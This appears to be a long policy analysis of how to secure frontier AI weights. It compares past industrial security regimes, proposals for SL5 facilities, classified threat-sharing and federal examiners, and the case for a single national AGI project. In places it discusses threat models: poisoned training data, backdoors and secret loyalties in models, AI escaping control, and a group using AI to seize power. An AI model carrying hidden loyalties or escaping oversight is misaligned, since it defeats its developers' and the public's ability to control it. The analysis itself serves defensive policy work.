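A security programme may be more likely to last when companies can pass the cost to someone else, as airlines and utilities can but small defence contractors often cannot. Chemical companies paid for their own protection and still wanted their programme renewed, because its watchlist checks gave them something that no company could buy. An AI programme might win similar support by warning developers when a foreign state is trying to recruit their staff.

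Under CMMC, small firms had the same duties as large firms holding the same information. This makes sense for security, because attackers want the information regardless of the size of the firm that holds it, but a fixed cost takes a much larger share of a small firm's income. Exempting small firms would have kept them in the market but given attackers easier targets. The government could avoid this trade-off by paying part of the cost for firms whose information most needs protection.

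### Does compliance improve security?

Critics complain that common standards produce paperwork instead of security. A company can write the required policy, pass an audit and still be easy to rob. The evidence from these industries gives the complaint some support.

The airport tests are the strongest evidence that a common standard doesn't guarantee security. Screeners had uniform procedures, training and equipment, yet testers got through 67 times out of 70. The first electricity standards let companies comply by listing few critical assets, and the chemical programme reported better security without measuring how vulnerable plants remained. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, argues that CMMC should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments made at one point in time. A company might make a serious mistake the day after it passes and still keep its certificate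 for three years.

The Pentagon's request for comments also asked contractors which security controls reduce risk and which cost a lot for little benefit, according to Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Officials had spent six years building a certification programme without settling that question. GAO found that the programme still used a 2020 version of the requirements, although federal standards officials had issued a new one in May 2024. Once the Pentagon adopts a new version, updating assessors' training and exams could take up to a year.

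The best evidence against the complaint is what inspectors found. At chemical plants, they discovered alarm systems that nobody was monitoring, badly controlled chemicals and missing background checks. These were real weaknesses that the plants' owners had either missed or left alone. The 2019 audit of defence contractors similarly showed that companies often had not done what they said they had. Travis, the chief executive of CMMC's accreditation body, argues that self-assessment has already failed and that nothing can replace outside verification. His organisation depends on outside verification for its work, but the audit supports his claim that self-assessment has failed.

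Both sides are partly right, because they describe different kinds of check. Inspectors can learn whether a company has a policy by reading documents, and whether people follow it by walking around the site, but they can learn whether it works only by trying to break in. Airport screening has the worst public results of the four programmes partly because undercover teams tested it this way and some of the results became public. There are no comparable public figures for power companies, chemical plants or defence contractors, so their better reputations may be weak evidence that their security is better.

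However, when realistic testing reveals a problem, someone has to make sure that the organisation corrects it, and then test again. Airport testers found serious weaknesses in 2011, and testers were still getting through in 2015.

### The closest case to frontier AI

Defence contracting is the closest match to AI development. Like AI developers, contractors are private companies with digital information that foreign states want to copy. They also used to judge their own security, as AI developers mostly still do in the United States. The 2019 audit's finding is therefore the most relevant in these cases. If companies with contractual duties and a powerful customer did not do what they had declared, AI developers may not either.

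The problems that stopped CMMC apply much less to AI. There are about a dozen frontier developers with published frameworks, compared with 200,000 defence suppliers, so a shortage of assessors is much less likely. A $593,800 bill might ruin a machine shop but would barely matter to a company that spends billions on research. Reaching RAND's higher security levels would cost a developer far more, but the expense would come from the protection itself, not from checking it.

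The same problems would recur if an AI programme covered developers' suppliers. A data contractor such as Mercor is more like a typical defence subcontractor than like OpenAI. A programme might have to limit which suppliers can access sensitive systems, because certifying all of them could take years.

CMMC also depended on the Pentagon's power as a customer. A company that failed to meet the standard could lose defence contracts, which matters a great deal to a firm that makes missile parts. An AI developer that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers could refuse the standard and give up the government work, so a standard for AI would probably need to be backed by law, as the electricity standards are.

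Electricity is a better guide to how officials could write that standard. Most of the people who understand how to protect a frontier model work for developers, much as most grid specialists work for power companies. Letting them draft the rules, with a regulator able to reject a weak draft, would use their knowledge without giving them the final decision. The early mistake over critical assets shows that officials should decide for themselves which models the standard covers. But utilities have much less reason than AI developers to neglect security, because few utilities are racing a competitor to build a new product.

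### Why the before-and-after record is weak evidence

None of these cases shows how the same industry would have done over the same period without a common standard. Governments usually act after a disaster, when many other things change too. After September 2001, airlines strengthened cockpit doors and passengers became more likely to fight back, so screening can explain only part of any drop in hijackings. Disasters are also unusual, so the following years would probably have looked better even if the government had done nothing.

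Rare attacks make the comparison harder. Suppose a patchwork of company policies leads to one successful attack every ten years on average, and a common programme halves that rate. The chance of a decade without a successful attack would be 37% under the patchwork and 61% under the programme. Ten quiet years would therefore be only weak evidence that the programme worked, and it could take several decades to tell the two apart.

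Officials missed the best opportunities to measure how well defences worked. The end of the chemical programme was close to a natural experiment, because the same 3,200 plants went almost overnight from following compulsory standards to using their own judgement. CISA could have compared their security before and after, but it had lost the power to inspect them, and when GAO asked for the old inspection data, CISA no longer kept it in a usable form. By June 2026, the agency had still not assessed the lapse's effects.

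CMMC might have allowed a comparison of contractors that assessed themselves and contractors with outside certification. But the Pentagon suspended the program before certification became compulsory, so the companies that now have certificates are largely those that chose to get one or had a customer who insisted. If they suffer fewer thefts, it may be because they already cared more about security.

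## What would a comprehensive AI security programme do?

The Pentagon's programme set security goals for contractors and left them to buy the protection themselves. That would not be enough for AI at the highest security levels, because some of the protection does not exist yet. According to IFP, no facility today can make full use of a frontier model while defending it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. A national programme would therefore have to develop some of the defences it requires.

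### The Institute for Progress's sprint

In 2025, IFP proposed a two-to-three-year national "sprint" towards SL5. Two White House bodies, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, would coordinate the agencies. The work would have five parts.

| Part | Main agencies | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA, CISA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Audit the code that developers depend on, rewrite weak components, and prove that critical programs behave as intended |
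| Hardware | DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department | Develop tamper-resistant chips and trace where components come from |
| People | CISA, CAISI, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Screen staff, limit what each person can reach, and help employees who receive threats |
| Facilities | The defence and energy departments, with CAISI, Commerce and Homeland Security | Study, test and then build highly secure data centres |
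| Shared operations | NSA, US Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies | Mount quarterly mock attacks and warn developers about foreign plans |

A leading developer may depend on billions of lines of code. The NSA and CISA would give companies better techniques for auditing that code, including programs supplied without their source code. In May 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet through flaws in a bought-in program of this kind. DARPA would build tools that replace insecure components without changing what the software does. It would also fund formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property, such as never sending weights to an unapproved address. Few companies have specialists in formal verification, so IFP wants tools that other engineers can use.

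Chip security needs public money for a different reason, which is to deal with the free-riding that Hirshleifer expected when one group must pay for an invention that everybody else can copy. The government already has ways to make hardware resist tampering and to stop it from leaking signals, but has kept some of them to itself. IFP wants agencies to release or license more of this technology and to fund new research until a prototype works in realistic conditions. Companies would then turn the technology into products.

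The Commerce Department would also trace components from the factory to the data centre, including along shipping routes, where someone could tamper with them. IFP suggests that the government might eventually keep a reserve of critical components, as it does with oil. The comparison works poorly for AI chips, which, unlike oil, become outdated within a few years.

CISA would develop staff screening with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which checks people for government clearances. Some checks might require changes to employment law, and IFP cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. Screening would come with technical limits, such as a cap on how fast anyone can move data out of the systems that hold the weights.

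IFP would build the data centres in three stages. Officials would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether they could convert an existing building. The defence or energy department would then pay for small prototypes that run trained models but do not train new ones. A prototype could also hold a model in an emergency, if the model proved more dangerous after training than its developer expected. Full-scale construction would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the buildings, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much like the energy department's national laboratories.

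Y-12 also combined government ownership with private operators, and its guards failed to stop an 82-year-old nun from breaking in. Under IFP's plan, the CIA and other agencies would attack the site every three months, a safeguard Y-12 lacked. Some of these attacks would start with an employee's login details, to find out what a rogue insider could do. Nuclear power plants face a comparable exercise only once every three years.

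The plan relies heavily on agencies that may not have the staff for it. It gives CISA tasks covering software and people, and the agency might also run the hardware test sites. But CISA lost about three-quarters of its active chemical security staff in the year to September 2025. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has urged Congress to examine whether the agency has enough people and money, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, and Senate appropriators have proposed more of both.

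### Preparing without committing

IFP accepts that strong security slows research. It therefore wants the government to create "optionality", the ability to raise security quickly, up to SL5, without deciding now to do so.

If the government builds a secure data centre that nobody has to use yet, developers lose little speed and have less reason to oppose the plan. The country also avoids paying the full cost of SL5 for models that turn out not to need it.

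However, someone has to decide when to use the option, and IFP does not name a trigger. If the decision stays with each developer, the pressures that discourage security today will also discourage companies from using it. A developer in a close race would have the most valuable model to protect and the strongest reason to delay. One part of the plan is less voluntary. IFP wants developers to fix critical weaknesses quickly after a mock attack, which would require either a law or a contract agreed beforehand.

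### What SL5 would look like in practice

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes what a developer would have to build. It specifies what SL5 adds to or changes in the US government's general catalogue of security controls, in ten areas that include access, staff, suppliers and physical protection. It is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

The first version focuses on the work that takes longest. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it needs years to plan and construct a shielded building. Chips take even longer, because manufacturers decide on a processor's security features long before they sell it. A developer that waits until it needs a tamper-resistant chip will be too late to influence the design.

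The whole SL5 network would have no connection to outside networks. Inside it, the weights would be kept in more restricted areas called weight enclaves, which would run only software that the company has tested and digitally signed. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection would make the weights slow to steal even if every other defence failed.

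A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a limit of one megabit per second, the theft would take 185 days, and the thief would have to use the entire connection that whole time without being noticed. The standard's actual limit may differ from the one used here. The limit does much less to protect insights, because a document describing a new training method would get through in seconds. To protect those, the standard relies on isolating the wider network and controlling people.

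This protection would inconvenience developers, many of whom want to train a single model across several distant data centres. These sites have to exchange large amounts of data, and under the standard, any transfer too big for the enclave's connection would have to travel on encrypted physical storage. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make such training infeasible, but speculate that some kinds could continue if couriers carried updates between sites once a day.

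The buildings would follow rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle classified information. These include shielding to block radio signals from equipment and double-doored entrances that stop an intruder from following an employee inside. Links between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. Staff would fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and even they could not work there alone.

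Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, as did Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Their involvement makes the requirements more likely to be workable, although contributors did not necessarily endorse all of them. Three of the main problems remain unsolved. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. It is uncertain whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

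The draft also leaves two important decisions to the developer. The developer chooses which models need SL5, and its own security chief or site manager certifies the buildings. A company could follow the standard faithfully and still judge itself, as companies do under their present frameworks.

The timetable may also be too slow. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic forecasts them for early 2027. If either is right, the models that most need SL5 could arrive before the buildings are ready.

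### A channel for classified warnings

Good buildings do not tell a developer who is trying to get in. Intelligence agencies may know, but they often cannot share it, because few people at AI companies have clearances or the equipment to receive secret messages. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where the two sides would work together permanently. ("Fusion" is the security agencies' term for combining information from different sources.)

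Rebecca Hersman's main example is a dispute over two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw both after someone found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow. The models returned 18 days later, after an agreement. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along.

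Through the centre, developers would learn what hostile groups are trying to do, and could design their tests and safeguards accordingly. Agencies would receive reports of suspicious users, with private details removed, and could look for patterns across companies. Hersman wants the centre to concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Organisations already have ways to warn each other about computer attacks, which are common, but attempts to build biological weapons are rare and much of what governments know about them is secret.

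Hersman thinks CAISI, the Frontier Model Forum and the information-sharing centres that many industries run do useful work. But none has the legal powers, secure computers and staff with security clearances needed to exchange the most sensitive intelligence. The partnerships that the White House offered in June could supply some of these, though she thinks they rely too much on temporary arrangements.

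Other proposals would put the channel elsewhere. IAPS's *After Mythos* would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central point, with CAISI contributing reports from industry and outside testers. It also recommends that the government learn more about how companies protect their unreleased models. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* would give one federal agency responsibility for the AI sector and have the industry set up its own sharing centre. An industry centre could begin sooner, but it would have trouble handling the secrets that an intelligence office holds. Companies, however, might hesitate to tell an intelligence office about their mistakes.

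Hersman's centre would deal mostly with the misuse of AI, but it could also help protect the AI itself if it covered theft and recruitment. For instance, an agency that learned of a foreign attempt to recruit an engineer would have a lawful and secure way to tell the employer. The centre would not fix a badly configured server, and a company could ignore its warnings.

### Who decides how much security is enough

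Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government must take responsibility for the security of frontier developers instead of leaving it to private business decisions. Closing any gap in that security would then be the government's job.

Feldman and colleagues address their eight measures to the president, who can act quickly by directing federal agencies without waiting for a new law. But presidents generally need Congress to approve new spending on the scale of IFP's data centres and to impose most new duties on private companies. A later president could also reverse the instructions to agencies.

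Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would go further in regulating the companies. His plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), has three parts: a common scale of hazards, federal examiners inside the companies, and legal liability for AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use in high-risk missions. Targeted News Service carried the announcement on 17 November 2026.

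The scale would classify models by how dangerous they are and therefore what protection they need. Federal standards officials, the energy department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it together within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Kelly compares it to the categories that officials already use for nuclear sites and biological laboratories.

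Such a scale would settle how much protection a given model needs, which RAND left open. Officials could assign one of RAND's levels to each kind of model, so Google DeepMind and Anthropic would no longer choose different protection for models with similar abilities. Requiring SL5 for one of the scale's upper categories could also provide the trigger missing from IFP's plan.

Six months may be too short to do this well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a different plan, OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, for relying on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and that it thought would take several years to create. Kelly's scale needs some of the same methods. Officials could publish a rough first version and revise it, but companies would then be making expensive decisions based on uncertain tests.

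Examiners would work inside each company while it builds its models, as officials already do at large banks. They would have full access to the company's facilities and models, and would check whether its safeguards fit the risk and protect the models from theft. Kelly would restrict the examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions.

Examiners would always be on site, so they could catch mistakes a company made between formal assessments. An examiner might have questioned OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its test continue after an alert. But people who work beside a company's staff every day can come to share their assumptions, or start considering a better-paid job there.

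The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes a similar plan with some protection against this problem. Besides the resident examiners, a separate federal team would test one type of risk, such as biological weapons, at every developer. Its members would see how the companies compare and would not depend on any one of them. In ARI's example, a developer notifies the government 45 days before using a new model internally, a stage that the current federal reviews can miss. ARI would let accredited private firms help with the checks only once there were enough of them to resist pressure from the companies they inspect.

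The liability part of Kelly's plan is narrower, and would not apply to a developer that sells only to businesses and consumers. Legal protections that Congress and the courts developed for makers of conventional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail. Kelly wants defence contractors to disclose known risks and serious security incidents, and to face penalties if they knowingly hide them. This would discourage a contractor from concealing that a model had been stolen or altered.

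Kelly's framework is an outline, not yet a bill, but Congress has several related bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would instead require developers to submit models to the NSA, usually for 30 days, for reviews of whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. A law that required tests only for these abilities would leave the same gap as the present executive order.

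### Which gap each design would close

The designs are mostly complementary, because each takes on a different task.

| Design | Gap it would close | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's sprint | Companies cannot create SL5 facilities and hardware alone | Deciding when developers must use them |
| SL5 Standard | Developers and builders have no common specification for SL5 | Choosing the models that need it, and outside checks |
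| Hersman's fusion centre | Companies and intelligence agencies each hold information that the other needs | Building and testing the defences |
| Feldman and colleagues' presidential steps | Security remains a private business decision | Lasting legal duties, which need Congress |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Companies choose their own level of security and judge their own compliance | Developing defences that do not exist yet |

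A full programme would need most of these tasks done in the right order. Examiners cannot enforce SL5 before anyone has built an SL5 data centre, and the data centre is of little use unless a rule or incentive leads a developer to move its model there.

Deterrence is largely missing from the plans. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities for AI security, and the group ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from theft or sabotage as the most important. IFP's sprint and Kelly's framework would both make an attack harder, but neither covers how the United States would respond to a state that tried one. The president and the intelligence agencies would probably make that decision, whichever body supervised the developers.

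In the same exercise, specifications for high-quality red-team tests ranked second for cost-effectiveness, which supports IFP's emphasis on mock attacks. However, the paper discloses a conflict of interest, since three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and helped design the exercise.

### What a national programme would leave open

An American programme would have little direct power over developers in other countries. A terrorist group that could not steal a dangerous model from a well-defended American company might steal one from a Chinese company instead. People familiar with the White House's own reviews expected them to have the same limit, covering only leading models from US developers, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

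The US government's main instrument against Chinese developers is control over advanced chips, which it has used inconsistently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May, officials had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in other countries. Chip controls make stolen weights less useful, because a thief with few chips can run fewer copies of the model, but they don't make foreign developers more secure.

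Open-weight models are harder to deal with because their developers publish the weights, which the programme is meant to protect. AISI estimated in July that the leading Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, so guarding a closed model's weights may keep others from getting its abilities for no longer than that.

Congress is considering a partial response. A bill by Gottheimer and the New York Republican Nick LaLota would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. This might protect agencies from a model with a hidden backdoor, but it would not stop criminals from using models they had already downloaded.

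The third problem is distillation, which copies a model through normal access to it. An SL5 building can keep the weights from being stolen, but a company that sells its model has to give customers its answers. The draft standard covers this by including a model's outputs among the assets to protect. Protecting outputs is practical for a model that only a few employees use, but much less so for one with millions of customers. A developer could avoid distillation entirely by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the income from selling it.

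Theft and distillation can also reinforce each other. The Cipher Brief warns that a state could steal an unreleased model and then distil it into smaller ones that need fewer chips.

### What eight months would buy

The usual reply to these objections is that a developer cannot keep an ability to itself forever, but security can delay others from getting it.

If rivals would match a model in eight months anyway, preventing its theft protects at most eight months of lead. The benefit is smaller if the theft would have come later, because the lead shrinks every month. A thief who copies the weights two months after the model is finished gains six months, while one who copies them after seven months gains only one. The benefit also depends on how much security reduces the chance of theft. Cutting the chance of a theft at two months from 30% to 5% would save an average of 1.5 months of lead (25%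 of six).

The return on tens of billions of dollars is larger than it may seem, because the same data centre can protect one model after another. If a developer finishes a new model every four months and its rivals stay eight months behind, good security keeps them two models back for as long as this continues, instead of letting them catch up each time by stealing the new model as soon as it is finished.

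Stealing a model eight months before the thief would otherwise have had one could also matter far more if the model does AI research. If it makes research five times faster, as in Banerjee's example, a thief with enough chips could do 40 months' worth of ordinary research in that time instead of eight. This is the best reason to reserve SL5 for models that do AI research.

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of activating SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company that decided on the day it finished a model would have full protection for only the last two months of an eight-month lead. If rivals were four months behind, protection would arrive two months after they caught up. To be protected as soon as the model was finished, the company would have to start about six months before the end of training, when it might not know how capable the model would be. A hazard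 scale would therefore have to use forecasts of a model's abilities as well as tests of the finished model.

If rivals are only eight months behind because they copy answers and pick up leaked insights, a programme that reduced both could also lengthen the lead. For example, if copying and leaks save rivals four months, stopping both completely would extend the lead to twelve months, although no realistic programme would achieve this.

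Extra time helps the public only if somebody uses it to prepare. When Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model, it gave early access to organisations that defend computer systems, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Hersman doubts that the country is as ready for a model with comparable abilities in biology, because government and industry have no established way to share what they know about those threats. Eight months might be enough to repair a great deal of software, but it is a short time to set up a way to share that information and prepare for a new kind of biological attack.

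The argument about time applies to theft, not to secret modification. A backdoor in an American model would endanger the banks and agencies that use it, even if every rival already had an equally capable model. So protecting a model from tampering remains worthwhile for as long as people rely on it.

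## Would one national AI project be more secure than several?

A government that doubted it could protect several competing developers might choose to protect only one. It could merge the existing companies, or shut down all but the leader, so that a single project trained the country's frontier models. Davidson and Hadshar examine this option in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). By "western" they mostly mean American. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work.

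They found it unclear whether a single project would be more secure. Their tentative best guess was that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Their firmest conclusion was that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

They call development centralised only if one project does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Companies that need a government's permission for each large training run would still count as several projects. A commenter on the post objected that control this strict amounts to centralisation.

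### Fewer systems to defend

Merging the developers would leave fewer networks, and perhaps fewer models, to protect. One commenter gave the example of security staff having to check one set of software libraries, the ready-made code that programs rely on, instead of three slightly different ones. A single project could also spend more on security than any one company, and would probably work closely enough with the government to receive the best protection the state can offer.

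State protection is a weaker argument for merging than it seems, because the state could offer the same protection to several companies, as IFP proposes. Government sites are not always secure either. For example, activists reached the uranium store at Y-12.

Some of an organisation's exposure also depends on its size. Davidson and Hadshar imagine the government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with a single project of 1,000 people. An attacker would then have more than three times as many people to try to bribe or threaten. The increase comes from the hiring, since a merger alone would leave the number at 300. A critic in the discussion therefore thought it fairer to compare one project with several that had the same total resources, a comparison that favours the single project. Davidson and Hadshar expect the merger and the hiring to happen together, because they think the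 most likely reason for centralising is to beat China.

### A more attractive target

A single project might face stronger and earlier attacks, which would leave it less time to build its defences. It would have more computing power than any of the companies it replaced, so its models might be more valuable to steal. China might also take the merger as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive, and put more effort into theft.

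One commenter thought this argument mixed up two effects. A model with given abilities is worth the same to a thief whoever trained it, so a better-protected project should be less likely to lose it. Any speed-up in progress from the merger is a separate effect. One author replied that the decision to merge would itself change China's behaviour, even if the models were no better than before, and the commenter accepted that this was plausible. Neither had evidence about how China would react, and this is probably the weakest part of the case against a single project.

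Early attacks would also hit less capable models, whose theft would do less harm. The authors conceded this, but were not confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous.

A single project may be more secure against some attackers than others. Stronger defences would stop some criminal groups and less capable states from stealing a frontier model. China has more skill and would have more reason to try. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think a single project is more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing it.

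### How safe would the single project have to be?

The main reply in the discussion was that a group of projects is only as secure as its weakest member. The same commenter added that more projects mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. One of the authors answered that the US government could probably provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. The answer included no costing, and no developer has reached SL5. Competing companies could share secure buildings to save money, but an attacker who got into one would find several companies' models there.

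Suppose that three projects each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. By this measure, merging the three into a single project reduces the total risk as long as the single project's own risk is below 27.1%, which is more than twice the risk of any one of the three.

This measure is appropriate if an attacker would be satisfied with any of the three models. If only the leading project's weights matter, the relevant risk with three projects is 10%, and a single project is more secure only if its risk is lower than that. The table shows how this threshold changes under other assumptions.

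| Alternative to a single project | What counts as a failure | A single project is safer if its risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Three projects at 10% | Any theft | 27.1% |
| Three projects at 10% | Theft from the leader | 10% |
| Three projects at 10%, all through one shared flaw | Any theft | 10% |
| Three projects at 3%, after government help | Any theft | 8.7% |
| Two projects at 10% | Any theft | 19% |
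| Six projects at 10% | Any theft | 46.9% |

If the government can reduce each project's risk to 3%, merging them improves security only if the single project is safer than any of the three was originally. The security case for merging therefore depends heavily on whether the government could protect several projects well.

In a later exchange, someone who appears to be one of the authors wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. The table gives some support to this, since going from six projects to two cuts the risk by about 28 percentage points, while going from two to one cuts it by only 9 more.

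The example can also include the extra attacks that a single project might attract. Suppose that each of the three projects faces one serious attempt a year, with a 10% chance of success, and that a single project's better defences reduce this to 3.3% per attempt. Four attempts a year would bring the single project's risk to 12.6%, which is worse than the leading project's 10% if only the leader's weights matter. It would take ten attempts to push the risk above 27.1%, the chance that at least one of the three projects is breached. This fits the authors' view that a single project would do more to keep AI from weaker groups than from China.

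All these percentages are invented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft that could be used to estimate real ones.

### Power without competitors

Davidson and Hadshar decided against a single project because of what its owners could do with it. Competition gives companies a strong reason to sell good models soon and cheaply. A monopoly could sell a weaker model at a high price and keep its best one for itself, leaving everybody else with much less capable AI. A single project would also be closer to the government, because a president can become much more involved in one project than in five. The government and the project would then be less able to restrain each other.

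A single project would also have no competitors able to expose wrongdoing. The main example is a model with a secret loyalty to the people who built it, which few people outside frontier developers have the skill to detect. Having several projects raises the chance that at least one suffers a theft, but it also raises the chance that at least one discovers a secret loyalty in another's model. If each of four competitors had an independent 20% chance of discovering it, the chance that at least one did would be 59%. Without competitors, detection would depend mainly on the project's own auditors and on officials, some of whom might be involved.

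Competition can also make secret loyalties more likely. The authors note that a chief executive in a close race would find it easier to justify skipping the checks that prevent them. Competitors could find a secret loyalty in a rival's model only if they had enough access to test the model.

A government could try to restore some of these restraints through rules. It might let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Davidson and Hadshar object that such rules would be "easier to go back on" than competition. A company that overcharges loses customers whether or not its managers approve of competition, but a rule lasts only as long as the people in power keep it. Officials can weaken even a well-established check, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it let power plants run their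 own mock attacks. In the worst case Davidson and Hadshar consider, a small group uses the project's AI to seize permanent control of the country.

A merger adds less to this danger if power would become concentrated even without one. A leading company that automated its own research might pull so far ahead that its competitors no longer mattered. Davidson and Hadshar suggest preventing this with outside oversight, cheap access to models nearly as good as the leader's best, or a duty to sell competitors the weights of somewhat older models. Selling weights would reduce security, because every buyer would have another copy to guard.

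### If theft or loss of control is worse

The authors accept that they could be wrong if the spread of dangerous technology or people losing control of AI is a much bigger risk than concentrated power. They doubt this but have not modelled it. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many people in the field would estimate.

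A commenter argued for a single project by comparing AGI development to drawing balls from an urn in which some are catastrophic. Each project is another draw. If every draw has an independent 5% chance of producing an AI that escapes control, the risk of at least one escape is 5% with one project and 14.3% with three. The commenter wanted the single project to be carefully controlled, inspecting each ball and stopping if it found a problem.

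One author replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve the problem, and that one responsible developer might find a solution the rest could use. The author gave the example that five projects, two of which have succeeded, are probably safer than one project with a two-in-five chance of success. The commenter doubted that companies would share something so valuable.

They also disagreed about whether good AI can protect people from bad AI. The commenter thought that attacking is easier than defending, so one dangerous system could cause a disaster that several safe ones could not prevent. The question matters equally for theft. A stolen model is still a serious problem if defence is easier, but other models can help contain it. If attack is easier, one stolen copy may be enough to cause a disaster, and reducing the number of places to steal from becomes more important than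 preserving competition.

Another commenter pointed out that concentrated power is a danger only if people remain in control of the AI. Someone who thinks people will probably lose control should care mostly about how careful the first project is, and very little about how many other projects there are.

A single project might be easier to stop because fewer people would have to agree. Combining the country's computing power could also extend its lead over China and give it time to pause. But the merger might prompt China to do the same, and slowing down might be politically difficult for a project founded to win a race. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a similar trade-off for government control in general, which could limit how many people have access to dangerous AI but make the international race more hostile.

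### Safeguards inside a single project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a US government project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether to centralise. The proposal's seven parts cover how staff report risks, when work must pause, a board, audits, preparation for international crises, technology for checking treaty compliance, and limits on using AI to do the project's research.

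Staff would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever the project increased its computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president and the project's leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Employees who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel anonymously, through someone who spoke for them.

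Any technical employee who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run, which would give a saboteur an easy way to interrupt the work. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk because a junior engineer may be the first to notice a problem, but would limit it by requiring more senior approval for any pause of more than about an hour.

A civilian board of technical experts would decide whether to train a larger model or begin using one inside the project. At the main checkpoints, the technical staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that continuing was safe. An act of Congress would give the board its powers, so the project's managers could not simply overrule it. Its membership could follow that of the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites, which has up to five members, no more than three from the same party. The energy department can reject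 that board's recommendations, so the AI board would need much stronger powers.

The people running a single project could apply these rules without worrying that a less careful American competitor would overtake them. That worry led Anthropic to drop its old commitments. But foreign competitors would remain, and fear of them could influence the board too.

The safeguards only partly answer Davidson and Hadshar. Legal powers are harder to withdraw than a company policy, and an independent auditor could discover some of what competitors would have exposed. But if Congress followed the nuclear model, the president would nominate the board's members. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for responding to a group inside the project that tries to seize power, which might involve an emergency shutdown or the armed forces. Such a plan works only if the people who command the armed forces are not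 part of the group. The proposal largely excludes concentration of power from its scope, and its safeguards are better suited to accidents.

Davidson and Hadshar propose limiting what the project may do. It would handle only pre-training, safety testing and closely related work, and more than five private companies would adapt the models and sell them. This would spread power more widely, but if the companies received the weights, a thief would again have several targets. If they worked on the project's own servers instead, the weights would stay in one place, but the project could cut off any company it disliked.

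### Sharing control between countries

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) proposes another way to restrain a single project. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Nine countries might found it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

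The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle everyday matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the principles it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the computing power would be outside the United States.

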